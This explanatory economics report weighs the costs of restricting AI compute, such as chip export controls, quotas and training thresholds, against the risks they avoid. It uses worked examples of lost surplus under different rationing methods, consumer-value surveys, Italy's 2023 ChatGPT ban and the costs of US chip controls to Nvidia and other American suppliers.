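# The economic costs of restricting compute for AI, and how to weigh them against the risks avoided

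## What compute controls restrict and why that has a cost

Compute is the computing power that people use to build and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. A compute control is any rule that limits who may use compute, how much they may use, for what, or when. Some governments already restrict the sale of advanced chips to rival countries. Other proposals would limit compute to slow the development of AI systems that might do serious harm.

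Developers use compute for training and inference. Training builds a model by running a learning algorithm over large amounts of data, and the compute it takes is usually measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Inference runs the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing code. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but popular services produce billions of answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reported that inference took up the majority of AI compute.

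### Three uses for the same chips

A company that builds frontier models, meaning models among the most capable of their time, uses its compute mainly to serve customers, do capability research and do safety research. Capability research includes training stronger models and running the experiments that lead up to it. Safety research aims to make models less likely to cause harm. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model of one such company and starts from an illustrative split of 50 percent for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety research.

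It is hard to establish how AI companies actually divide their compute between research and serving customers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for inference, with a larger research share the year before. Gan cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give a hypothetical disclosure in which capability research takes 64 percent and customers only 19 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable, but the range matters because a rule that takes a tenth of a company's compute does more damage to present services if customers use half of that compute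 than if most of it goes to research.

Capability research also involves more than large training runs. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. A rule on the size of single training runs therefore doesn't directly cover most research compute.

The three uses compete because a chip can do only so many operations in an hour. Gan quotes a filing in which the AI company Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. In Gan's model, the kind of loss from giving safety research more compute depends on which use the compute is taken from. If it is taken from customers, they get fewer services while they wait for new capabilities, which still arrive on their original dates. Taking it from capability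 research delays better models but leaves customers' share unchanged.

Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, though it expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to keep growing faster than the world total. A limit on the overall supply of chips would therefore affect many organisations that do no frontier research, including those that run search engines, translation and voice recognition.

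### Why governments can limit compute

AI development needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips are physical objects, and they identify four properties of chips that allow governments to control them.

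Large clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and needs a large building, a power connection and permits. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's total compute drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. An owner could still hide a site underground or inside another industrial facility, at some expense.

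Chips are also excludable, meaning whoever holds one can refuse to let others use it. But a company can use a chip without holding it, by renting one in another country over the internet. In November 2026 BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, issued a rule aimed at this workaround. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

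Compute can be counted, so a regulator who knows how many chips a site holds can work out the largest training run the site could carry out. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that a training run achieves 30 percent of that rate. At 30 percent, 20,000 chips perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP a day, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them a little over six months.

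Finally, few firms make the chips. At the time of the survey, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the design market for data-centre GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. A government with authority over one of these firms can affect supply everywhere. New producers cannot easily fill a gap, because a new plant takes years and many billions of dollars to build.

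A regulator can learn from all this where the hardware is and how much it can do, but much less about what the work is for. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. Even then, someone has to decide what counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary too fuzzy for an exact test and would rather restrict some harmless work than let capability research through under another name. A rule this broad is harder to evade, but restricting harmless work adds to its economic cost.

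The main kinds of control are these:

- Export controls forbid the sale of advanced chips to particular countries, or require a licence for it.
- Customer checks oblige cloud providers to establish who is renting large amounts of compute and, in some versions, to tell the government.
- Training thresholds attach duties such as reporting or safety testing to any training run above a set number of FLOP.
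- Quotas limit how many AI chips manufacturers may produce in a year.
- Caps on research compute limit the share of a company's compute that may go to capability research; Larsen and Dean discuss a cap of 15 percent.
- Bans on building data centres stop new capacity in a district or a whole country.
- Treaty limits commit several countries to common restrictions on training runs or chips, usually with some means of checking compliance.

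### The two-part problem

Limiting access to compute makes valuable work harder. A limit that prevents a dangerous AI system also prevents whatever good that system would have done. In their survey, Sastry and colleagues, who broadly favour governing AI through compute, warn that burdens on access to compute could impose meaningful economic costs. They also call compute controls a "blunt tool" that operates upstream of both the risks and the benefits of AI, and describe the opportunity costs of slowing or pausing AI development as "extremely high".

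Compute controls act upstream, withholding chips before anyone has used them for good or harm. The same cluster might have trained a model that helps design medicines, one that helps design pathogens, or one that does both. A fine or lawsuit after the event can penalize the harmful act and leave other uses alone. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend compute controls only for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards, such as catastrophes and some threats to national security.

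Training compute is a poor guide to danger among smaller models. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the survey by some of its contributors. Its training took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. A compute threshold low enough to cover a dangerous specialised model of that size would also cover harmless ones.

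Sastry and colleagues cite research by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that puts the digital economy at about 10 percent of US GDP. They attribute much of its growth to people mostly not needing permission to compute. Much of the digital economy makes no use of large AI clusters, so the 10 percent figure is not an estimate of what a control would cost. They also estimate that data-centre AI chips were fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. That share understates how much of the economy depends on AI chips, because one such chip does vastly more work than the chip in a household appliance, and AI has become a larger part of the economy since.

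The same section raises the worry that a customer check applying only to very large users today may later cover a sizable part of the AI industry, as ordinary users come to need more compute. The survey's example was a US executive order of October 2023 that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. No publicly known model had reached that level when the survey came out. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

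Some evidence supports this worry. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above that level by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a threshold set at the size of today's largest training run would be less than a hundredth of the size of the largest run three years later. However, the number of models above a threshold is not the number of businesses affected, and filing a report costs far less than waiting for permission. Sastry and colleagues suggest reviewing thresholds at least once a year.

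They also worry about the most drastic schemes, which would concentrate development of the most capable systems in one project or give several parties a veto over large training runs. Unless many firms could still build on the resulting models, the economy would lose the products those firms would have thought of.

### Measuring what a control gives up

Suppose a company runs 1,000 chips and plans to run 1,200 next year. A new rule limits it to 1,000 for that year.

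The *baseline* is what would have happened without the control, which here is 1,200 chips. The company still has every chip it started with, but the rule has left it with 200 fewer than the baseline. Suppose 120 of those missing chips would have served customers and 80 would have gone to capability research.

*Surplus* is the most users would pay for something, minus the cost of supplying it. Suppose customers would have paid up to $5 million for the year's work of the 120 chips, and supplying it would have cost $3 million ($2 million for the use of the chips and $1 million for power and staff). The surplus would have been $2 million. The price affects only how the customers and the company divide it. At a price of $4 million, the customers together would have gained $1 million, and so would the company.

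The *immediate cost* of a control is the value of the current uses of compute that it stops. In this case it is the $2 million in lost surplus, not the company's $4 million in lost revenue, because the money for chips, power and staff is still available for something else.

*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best thing given up when someone withholds a resource or uses it for another purpose. Suppose the company had already paid for the 120 chips and the rule forced it to leave them idle. The company would then save only the $1 million for power and staff, so the opportunity cost of the idle chips would be $4 million. If the rule instead allowed a university to use them for work worth $3 million after running costs, the net loss would fall to $1 million. A control on existing chips can therefore cost more than one on chips not yet made, and the cost depends heavily on which other uses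 remain legal.

*Delay cost* is the value lost because better AI arrives later than it would have. Suppose that without the 80 research chips, the company's next model comes out three months late. If that model gives users $12 million a year more in surplus than the old one, the delay costs $3 million. The company still does the same research, but more slowly, so its research spending falls little. If the chips were never bought, the total loss is about $5 million, not counting the harm avoided.

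A rule can change one of these costs without changing the other. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, points out that companies could use compute kept out of capability research to serve more customers or do safety research. If the rule in the example had allowed all 1,200 chips but moved the 80 research chips to serving customers, present users would have gained and the $3 million delay cost would have remained.

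An assessment of a proposed control then has six questions to answer, roughly in this order:

1. Which present uses does the control cut off, compared with the baseline, and how much surplus goes with them?
2. How much later does better AI arrive, and what does each month of waiting cost?
3. What harm does the control prevent, how likely was that harm, and what is it worth to avoid it?
4. At what point does a further month of delay cost more than the harm it prevents?
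5. What do rivals outside the control do in the meantime, and how much of the benefit survives if they do not slow down?
6. Which form of control gives the same protection at the lowest cost?

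## Estimating the value of the uses that are cut off

An assessor can estimate the immediate cost of a compute control in three steps:

1. State how much compute the control withdraws, and from which use.
2. Subtract whatever the affected users replace from elsewhere.
3. Value the rest by what users would have paid for it, less what it would have cost to supply.

The chip-hour (one chip running for one hour) is a convenient unit for the first step. The estimate has to include what the compute would have been used for as well as the amount, because compute taken from capability research adds to the delay cost instead.

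Compute withdrawn from one user may also go to another. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips stops some Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, but the chips still exist. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, suggested that such curbs may free capacity for American developers in the short term. If so, the worldwide loss is the value of what the Chinese companies would have done with the chips, minus the value of what the new users do with them. An assessor who counted only American users might find no immediate loss.

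Users who are cut off may turn to another provider, older chips, a smaller model or their own labour. These substitutes usually cost more or work less well, and the extra cost or lower quality still counts as part of the loss.

### A 10 percent cut in an illustrative market

Suppose a market uses 10 billion chip-hours a year at $2.50 each. Supplying a chip-hour also costs $2.50, including the chip, the building, power and staff, so sellers earn nothing beyond their costs. The price is close to what customers actually paid to rent Nvidia's H100 chip in mid-October, which EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put at $2.74 an hour, against a median advertised price of $3.53.

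The *elasticity* of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1 percent. Suppose it is −0.5 at the current price, so that a 10 percent rise in price reduces use by 5 percent. Suppose also that demand is a straight line. Then

Q = 15 − 2P,

where Q is billions of chip-hours a year and P is the price in dollars. At $2.50 users buy 10 billion chip-hours, and at $7.50 they buy none.

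Before the control, the most valuable chip-hour is worth $7.50 to its user and the least valuable is worth $2.50. The average is $5.00, which leaves an average surplus of $2.50 after the cost of supply. Total surplus is therefore $25 billion a year.

A control now cuts supply by 10 percent, to 9 billion chip-hours. If sellers ration by price, the price rises to $3.00, where users want only 9 billion. Uses worth between $2.50 and $3.00 per chip-hour stop. They were worth $2.75 on average and cost $2.50 to supply, so the lost surplus averages $0.25 per chip-hour, or $0.25 billion over 1 billion chip-hours. The remaining users pay an extra $0.50 for each of 9 billion chip-hours, which moves $4.5 billion from buyers to sellers.

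Suppose instead that the price stays at $2.50, perhaps because of long contracts or a price cap, and the cut falls on users at random. The lost chip-hours then include some worth $7 as well as some worth $2.60. The average loss of surplus is $2.50 per chip-hour, for a total of $2.5 billion. If the cut fell on the most valuable uses first, the total would be $4.75 billion.

| How the cut falls | Buyers lose | Sellers gain | Surplus destroyed |
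|---|---|---|---|
| By price, which rises to $3.00 | $4.75 billion | $4.5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| On users at random | $2.5 billion | nothing | $2.5 billion |
| On the most valuable uses first | $4.75 billion | nothing | $4.75 billion |

The amount of compute withdrawn is the same in every row. Random rationing destroys ten times as much value as price rationing because a price rise leads users to give up the uses they value least. But buyers as a group would prefer the random cut, which costs them $2.5 billion instead of $4.75 billion, so they may well lobby for a price cap even though it makes the total loss larger.

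A country can lose from the $4.5 billion transfer even though the world as a whole does not. If all the buyers were in one country and all the sellers in another, the buyers' country would lose the full $4.75 billion.

The factor of ten comes from the size of the cut. With straight-line demand, random rationing destroys the same share of total surplus as the share of compute withdrawn, here 10 percent, while price rationing destroys the square of that share, here 1 percent. A 20 percent cut would destroy $1 billion under price rationing and $5 billion under random rationing, so the factor would fall to five. Changing the elasticity changes both losses in the same proportion. At an elasticity of −1, each would be half as large.

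The assumption that demand is a straight line affects the estimate for the random cut much more than the estimate for price rationing. If the elasticity were −0.5 at every price, the loss from price rationing would be about $0.28 billion, hardly different from before. But the average surplus would have no finite value, because some users would pay any price. An assessor can estimate the loss from price rationing knowing only how demand behaves near the current price, but estimating the loss from random rationing requires knowing what the keenest users would pay. Market prices provide little evidence of that.

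Some rules that ignore price are less harmful than a random cut. If a provider gave each customer 10 percent fewer chip-hours, the customers could choose which of their jobs to drop. If the customers were identical, the result would be as efficient as a price rise. If they differed, letting them resell their allowances would help. An assessor should therefore find out who decides which uses stop, and whether users can trade their allowances.

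The loss in the example is smaller if users can replace some of the missing chip-hours with older chips. Suppose they can replace 0.6 billion, and the older chips do the same work for $2.70 per chip-hour replaced. If sellers ration by price, the price rises only to $2.70, and users give up the other 0.4 billion chip-hours. The replacements cost an extra $0.12 billion to supply, and the lost uses would have produced $0.04 billion of surplus. The total loss is therefore $0.16 billion instead of $0.25 billion.

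The loss is larger if no replacements exist and the control idles chips that companies have already bought, because idling them saves only the cost of power and staff, perhaps $0.50 an hour. The other $2.00 an hour is not saved, which adds $2 billion to the loss whichever uses are cut. The total is then $2.25 billion under price rationing and $4.5 billion under random rationing, so the method of rationing still matters, but it changes the loss only by a factor of two.

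### Prices and shortages in 2026

Market prices for AI compute rose sharply during 2026. In June, the Chinese financial site 中财网, in *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), cited research showing that providers had sold out of on-demand capacity for every type of AI chip. Buyers of 1,000 chips faced a wait of 12 to 15 months. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen from $1.70 to $2.35, and the newer B200's was rising from $2.63 to $5.10. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices*, reports that the cloud provider Nebius raised its on-demand prices for four Nvidia chip models by 17 to 21 percent from 1 October.

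By late November there were signs of a surplus. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Parekh reported that SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centres, had cut its hourly price for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. Brokers said in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* that some start-ups had more servers than they could use.

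In the last full week of November, however, the B200's rental price rose 4.7 percent to $9.52 an hour, while the price of the B300, a more expensive Blackwell chip, fell 5.7 percent to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These sources measure prices in different ways, so comparing the June and November figures gives only a rough estimate of how much the B200's price rose.

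The immediate cost of a control therefore depends on its timing. A user who lost access to 1,000 chips in June would have struggled to replace them, but in late November the same user might have rented a start-up's unwanted servers. When capacity has sold out, the posted price is also lower than what the next customer in the queue would pay, so an assessor who relies on it will underestimate the loss.

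In practice, providers ration partly by price and partly by other means. Leicht wrote in *Cut Off*, a 2026 essay on access to frontier models, that leading developers repeatedly run short of compute and respond by reducing what they offer. Developers also choose their customers. For security reasons, Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected companies. Waiting lists and usage limits don't sort uses by value as well as prices do, but they aren't random. The true loss from a control probably lies between the two results in the example, so an assessor should calculate both.

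The evidence on elasticity is weak. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that average prices fell 39 percent in a month while customers used 79 percent more tokens, the small pieces of text in which companies measure AI use. If the lower price had caused all of the growth, the elasticity would be about −1.2. In the example, that would reduce the loss to roughly $0.1 billion if price determines which uses are cut off, and $1 billion if they are cut off at random. But use was already growing quickly, and the average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, so the response to price alone was probably weaker than −1.2.

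### Surveys of what AI is worth to its users

Many people use AI tools without paying, so revenue is a poor measure of what they would lose if access were cut off. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure the value directly. Their first estimate, reported in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), was that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, in 2024. Four leading companies took in about $7 billion of US revenue from generative AI that year.

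Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, followed this with larger surveys, of about 1,500 US adults in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all generative AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. A computer picked the sum at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers, in which the chance that a person accepts an offer of p dollars is

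Λ(α + β ln p).

Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers estimate α and β from the data. The median valuation, exp(−α/β), is the offer that half of users would accept. The mean is the area under the curve showing the share of users who refuse each offer, up to the $500 limit.

The mean value per user rose from $98 a month in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, and the median rose from $3.39 to $11.48. Multiplying the March mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion. *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen's online update of the survey, put the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. The number of users was still growing, but the mean value per user had slipped since March.

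Someone who gives up a paid tool also stops paying for it. Nguyen points out that people take this saving into account when they answer, so the survey already measures value minus the price. But people usually want more money to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, so the survey figures are likely to be higher than the surplus an assessor would calculate from willingness to pay.

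The $183 billion is an estimate of what users would lose if every generative AI tool disappeared, and most compute controls would cause a far smaller loss. Estimating the cost of a 10 percent cut as 10 percent of that figure, or about $18 billion, assumes that the cut falls on users at random.

This assumption matters a great deal because the mean is far above the median. In March 2026 half of users, about 58 million people, would have given up AI for $11.48 a month or less. If a control removed exactly those users, the loss would be at most $7.9 billion a year, under 5 percent of the total, compared with about $86 billion if it removed half of users at random. But the people who value AI least probably use little compute, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that frequency of use was the strongest predictor of how much a person valued the tools. Turning them away would therefore free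 much less than half of the compute.

The estimate does not include employers' gains from their staff using AI, and it may miss AI that works inside search engines and customer service. It may also understate the value to the 12 percent of respondents who refused $500, the highest offer. The survey does not include AI companies' profits or losses either. Leicht describes developers as subsidising consumer subscriptions, and where a company spends more on serving a user than the user pays, its loss should be subtracted from the user's gain.

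Revenue comparisons need similar care. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their estimate with the $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide spent on generative AI models in 2025, a figure that excludes sales to businesses. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that companies producing AI models had grown extremely fast and now accounted for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. A consumer survey covers only part of the loss from a control that affects business customers.

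### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

Surveys record what people expect to lose, but Italy's ban on ChatGPT was an early chance to observe what happened when a government withdrew an AI tool. The Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban at the end of the month.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT and then recovered. That figure is still cited, but it refers only to the chance that a developer with an employer or other organisation on their profile published a finished version of a program. On an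 ordinary day, only 2.4 percent of these developers did so. The ban had no significant effect on their total activity, or on developers who listed no organisation.

The same economists later replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 developers and adds Spain to the comparison. They measured how activity changed in Italy between the four working days before the ban and the four after it, then subtracted the change in the other countries over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes influences common to all the countries, such as the approach of Easter.

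The study found no significant overall change in the share of Italian developers who produced something on a given day, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 4 percent. The share who closed an issue (a bug report or request attached to a project) on a given day did fall, by about 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4 percent. Less experienced developers, those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions in 2023, and beginners lost time on them.

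The ban was a weak test of what losing AI would cost, because developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and the newly launched chatbots Claude and Bard. Searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, also jumped in Italy within days. The 2024 study supports subtracting the uses that replacements can cover before valuing a loss, and it gives a reason not to assume that every lost use was valuable. Its numbers are a poor guide to the effects of a control today, because current models complete software tasks that ChatGPT could not attempt in 2023.

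### Data-centre spending is a cost

In an assessment, spending on data centres is a cost, although politicians and commentators often count it as a benefit of AI because it is so large. In the example, it is part of the $2.50 cost of supplying each chip-hour. If a control prevents a data centre from being built, the economy can use the labour, materials and electricity for something else. Counting the spending as a benefit would imply that AI becomes more valuable to society whenever chips become more expensive.

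A sudden stop can still do harm, because builders and suppliers do not find other work at once. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated the effect with FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy. Companies were spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and their equipment, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Furman removed the part above the earlier trend, which had reached 1.3 percent of GDP, and used the model to calculate what would have happened without it.

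The buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. For this estimate, Furman assumed that 75 percent of the extra spending went to imports, which add nothing to American production. The effect was 0.6 percent after including the extra spending by households made richer by rising AI-related share prices. The buildout also lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

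These results are much smaller than some earlier figures. Furman calculated in 2025 that without data centres and related technology, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1 percent in the first half of that year (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). That calculation subtracts one kind of spending and leaves everything else unchanged. Without the boom, imports and interest rates would also have been lower, and the lower rates would have helped other kinds of investment. Furman notes that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Carollo and colleagues found that the boom had raised the price of inputs such as memory chips. A control that slowed the buildout would free some of these resources for other buyers.

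If the boom ended and the AI share gains disappeared, the model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter point lower the year after. Furman says this would be "nothing resembling a recession". Half a percent of GDP is still around $170 billion. Most compute controls would have a much smaller effect, because they would not end data-centre construction or wipe out all the AI share gains.

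The model Furman uses, FRB/US, may understate the damage. In *What If?*, he warns that it tends to show small responses and handles the financial system poorly. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* gives a higher estimate, with AI investment and the stock boom together adding more than a percentage point to GDP growth.

The estimated cost depends heavily on share prices. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) uses an estimate that households spend about 2.7 cents more for each extra dollar of share wealth. At that rate, a $3 trillion fall in share values would reduce yearly consumption by about $81 billion. According to the post, this alone would probably not make GDP shrink, but disorder in financial markets could make matters worse.

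An assessor should count this harm as a separate, temporary cost, covering only what people and equipment would have produced while idle. The total should not include the fall in data-centre spending itself. Announcing a control in advance or phasing it in would reduce the cost by giving companies time to adjust.

### Counting the same loss several times

Several businesses handle the same compute before it reaches a user, and each can truthfully report that a control has reduced its revenue. Adding up these reported losses overstates the total loss.

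In the earlier example of a random cut of 1 billion chip-hours, users lose work worth $5 billion and the cloud provider loses $2.5 billion in rent. Of that rent, $1.5 billion would have gone to the chipmaker and $1 billion would have paid for power, buildings and staff. If the users, the cloud provider and the chipmaker each report their losses, the total is $9 billion, although the control destroys only $2.5 billion of surplus.

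| | Loses | No longer spends | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | $5.0 billion of completed work | $2.5 billion on rent | $2.5 billion |
| Cloud provider | $2.5 billion of rent | $2.5 billion on chips, power, buildings and staff | nothing |
| Chipmaker | $1.5 billion of sales | $1.5 billion on production | nothing |
| Total | $9.0 billion | $6.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The error comes from leaving out the middle column. The rent the cloud provider loses is money users keep, and the chipmaker's lost sales are money the cloud provider keeps. An assessor can add up each party's net loss, or take the value of the lost work and subtract the labour and materials that the control saves. Both methods give $2.5 billion.

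Real chipmakers earn large profits, and losing those profits counts as a loss. If the $1.5 billion worth of chips cost only $0.5 billion to make, the chipmaker would lose $1 billion in profit and the total loss would rise to $3.5 billion.

Share prices can introduce another double count. If investors expect a control to reduce a chipmaker's profits for years, the company's share price drops as soon as they hear of the control. The drop roughly reflects the investors' estimate of all those future losses, so an assessor who adds it to the lost profits of each later year counts those losses twice.

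## What export controls on AI chips have cost

US controls on chip sales to China are the largest test so far of restricting compute. They have been in place in some form since October 2022, long enough for companies and economists to estimate the losses. Most of the estimates cover only American sellers' losses, and several count chips that the sellers could have sold to other buyers.

### From the first ban to the November 2026 rule

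The first ban covered AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, from 2020. McGuire says in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the goal was to make it harder for China to develop or run AI models at scale. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell in China.

Policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. Meanwhile, in response to an unexpectedly strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the Commerce Department also required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip. By July the government had assured Nvidia that it would grant those licences, according to Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports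 to China can backfire* (2025). In December President Trump said he would also allow sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

A BIS rule of January 2026 required officials to review applications to export the H200 one by one and capped exports at half the volume shipped to US customers. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing then restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

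On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China. She did not explain why. The rule on remote access to data centres took effect two days later.

According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold in the new rule applies to a data centre, or a group of linked ones, that provides companies from the restricted countries with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100's is about 15,800 with 16-bit numbers, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,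 Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

### What American sellers lost

In April 2025 Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 chips it could no longer sell and parts it had agreed to buy. Brookings gives the charge as over $5 billion. Nvidia eventually recorded a smaller charge, $4.5 billion, because it could reuse some of the parts.

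This is Nvidia's own accounting figure, and it measures the loss against a world in which the H20 stayed legal. The loss was real to the extent that nobody else wanted a chip designed to stay under an export limit. But much of it occurred because the change was sudden. If the government had announced the requirement before Nvidia built up its stock, the company could have used the same factory time to make something else.

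The best-known estimate for the wider economy comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024). Crosignani, Han and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studied what happened to American suppliers when the US government put their Chinese customers on its export control lists. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published the paper as a staff report, with a note that the views are the economists' own.

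The study compares each supplier's actual share return on day t, Rₜ, with the return that its usual relationship to the wider stock market would predict, R̂ₜ. The predicted return is the baseline. Adding up the differences gives the cumulative abnormal return:

CAR = Σ (Rₜ − R̂ₜ), from 10 days before the announcement to 20 days after.

Across 250 export-control announcements between 2010 and 2022, the abnormal fall in the market value of 156 suppliers averaged 2.5 percent, or $857 million per supplier and $130 billion in total.

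Crosignani and colleagues compared affected suppliers with exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. Revenue, profitability and employment fell at the affected companies, though capital spending did not fall significantly. Over the next three years the suppliers found no replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. They also ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers who were not on any list than they otherwise would have. The economists suggest that suppliers feared their goods would reach a listed company through an unlisted one, or that more controls were coming.

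The $130 billion figure is a poor estimate of what the AI chip controls cost. The think tank CEPA attributes it to "the new controls", but the study's sample ends in 2022, the year the ban on AI chips began. The study also covers suppliers of every kind, mostly in electronics and industrial machinery. CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, which relied on the study to assess the chip controls, called it the only prominent study at the time to quantify their effect on the American chip industry.

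The $130 billion is not an annual cost either, because share prices reflect expected losses for years ahead. Some of the lost profits went to other companies, so the world lost less than the United States did. Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American suppliers of the listed Chinese companies increased their revenue. In a later paper, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that mutual funds with more money in the affected suppliers performed worse. The funds bore part of the loss as shareholders in those suppliers, so adding their losses to the $130 billion would count the same loss twice.

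The largest annual figure comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives some of its funding from technology companies. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, a model from 2025, estimates what would happen if American companies stopped selling chips of any kind to China. The calculation has three steps, with 2024 as the baseline:

1. The world bought about $631 billion of chips, and China accounted for 24 percent of that, or $151 billion.
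2. American companies supplied 50.7 percent of China's purchases, so a complete break would cost them $77 billion in sales.
3. American chip companies spend 17.7 percent of revenue on research and development, so their research spending would fall by about $14 billion, from $56 billion to roughly $43 billion.

Actual controls are much narrower. Logic chips make up $26 billion of the $77 billion in Chinese revenue, and many of those chips have nothing to do with AI. In ITIF's mildest scenario, the government bars sales only to Chinese companies on a restricted list. American sellers then lose 10 percent of their Chinese revenue, or about $8 billion, and cut research spending by about $1 billion.

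ITIF also assumes that foreign rivals take over every lost sale. That could happen only if the United States did not use its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods that depend on American technology. The United States does use it for advanced AI chips, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps the product rule's worldwide scope. A Taiwanese or South Korean company therefore can't simply fill Nvidia's orders.

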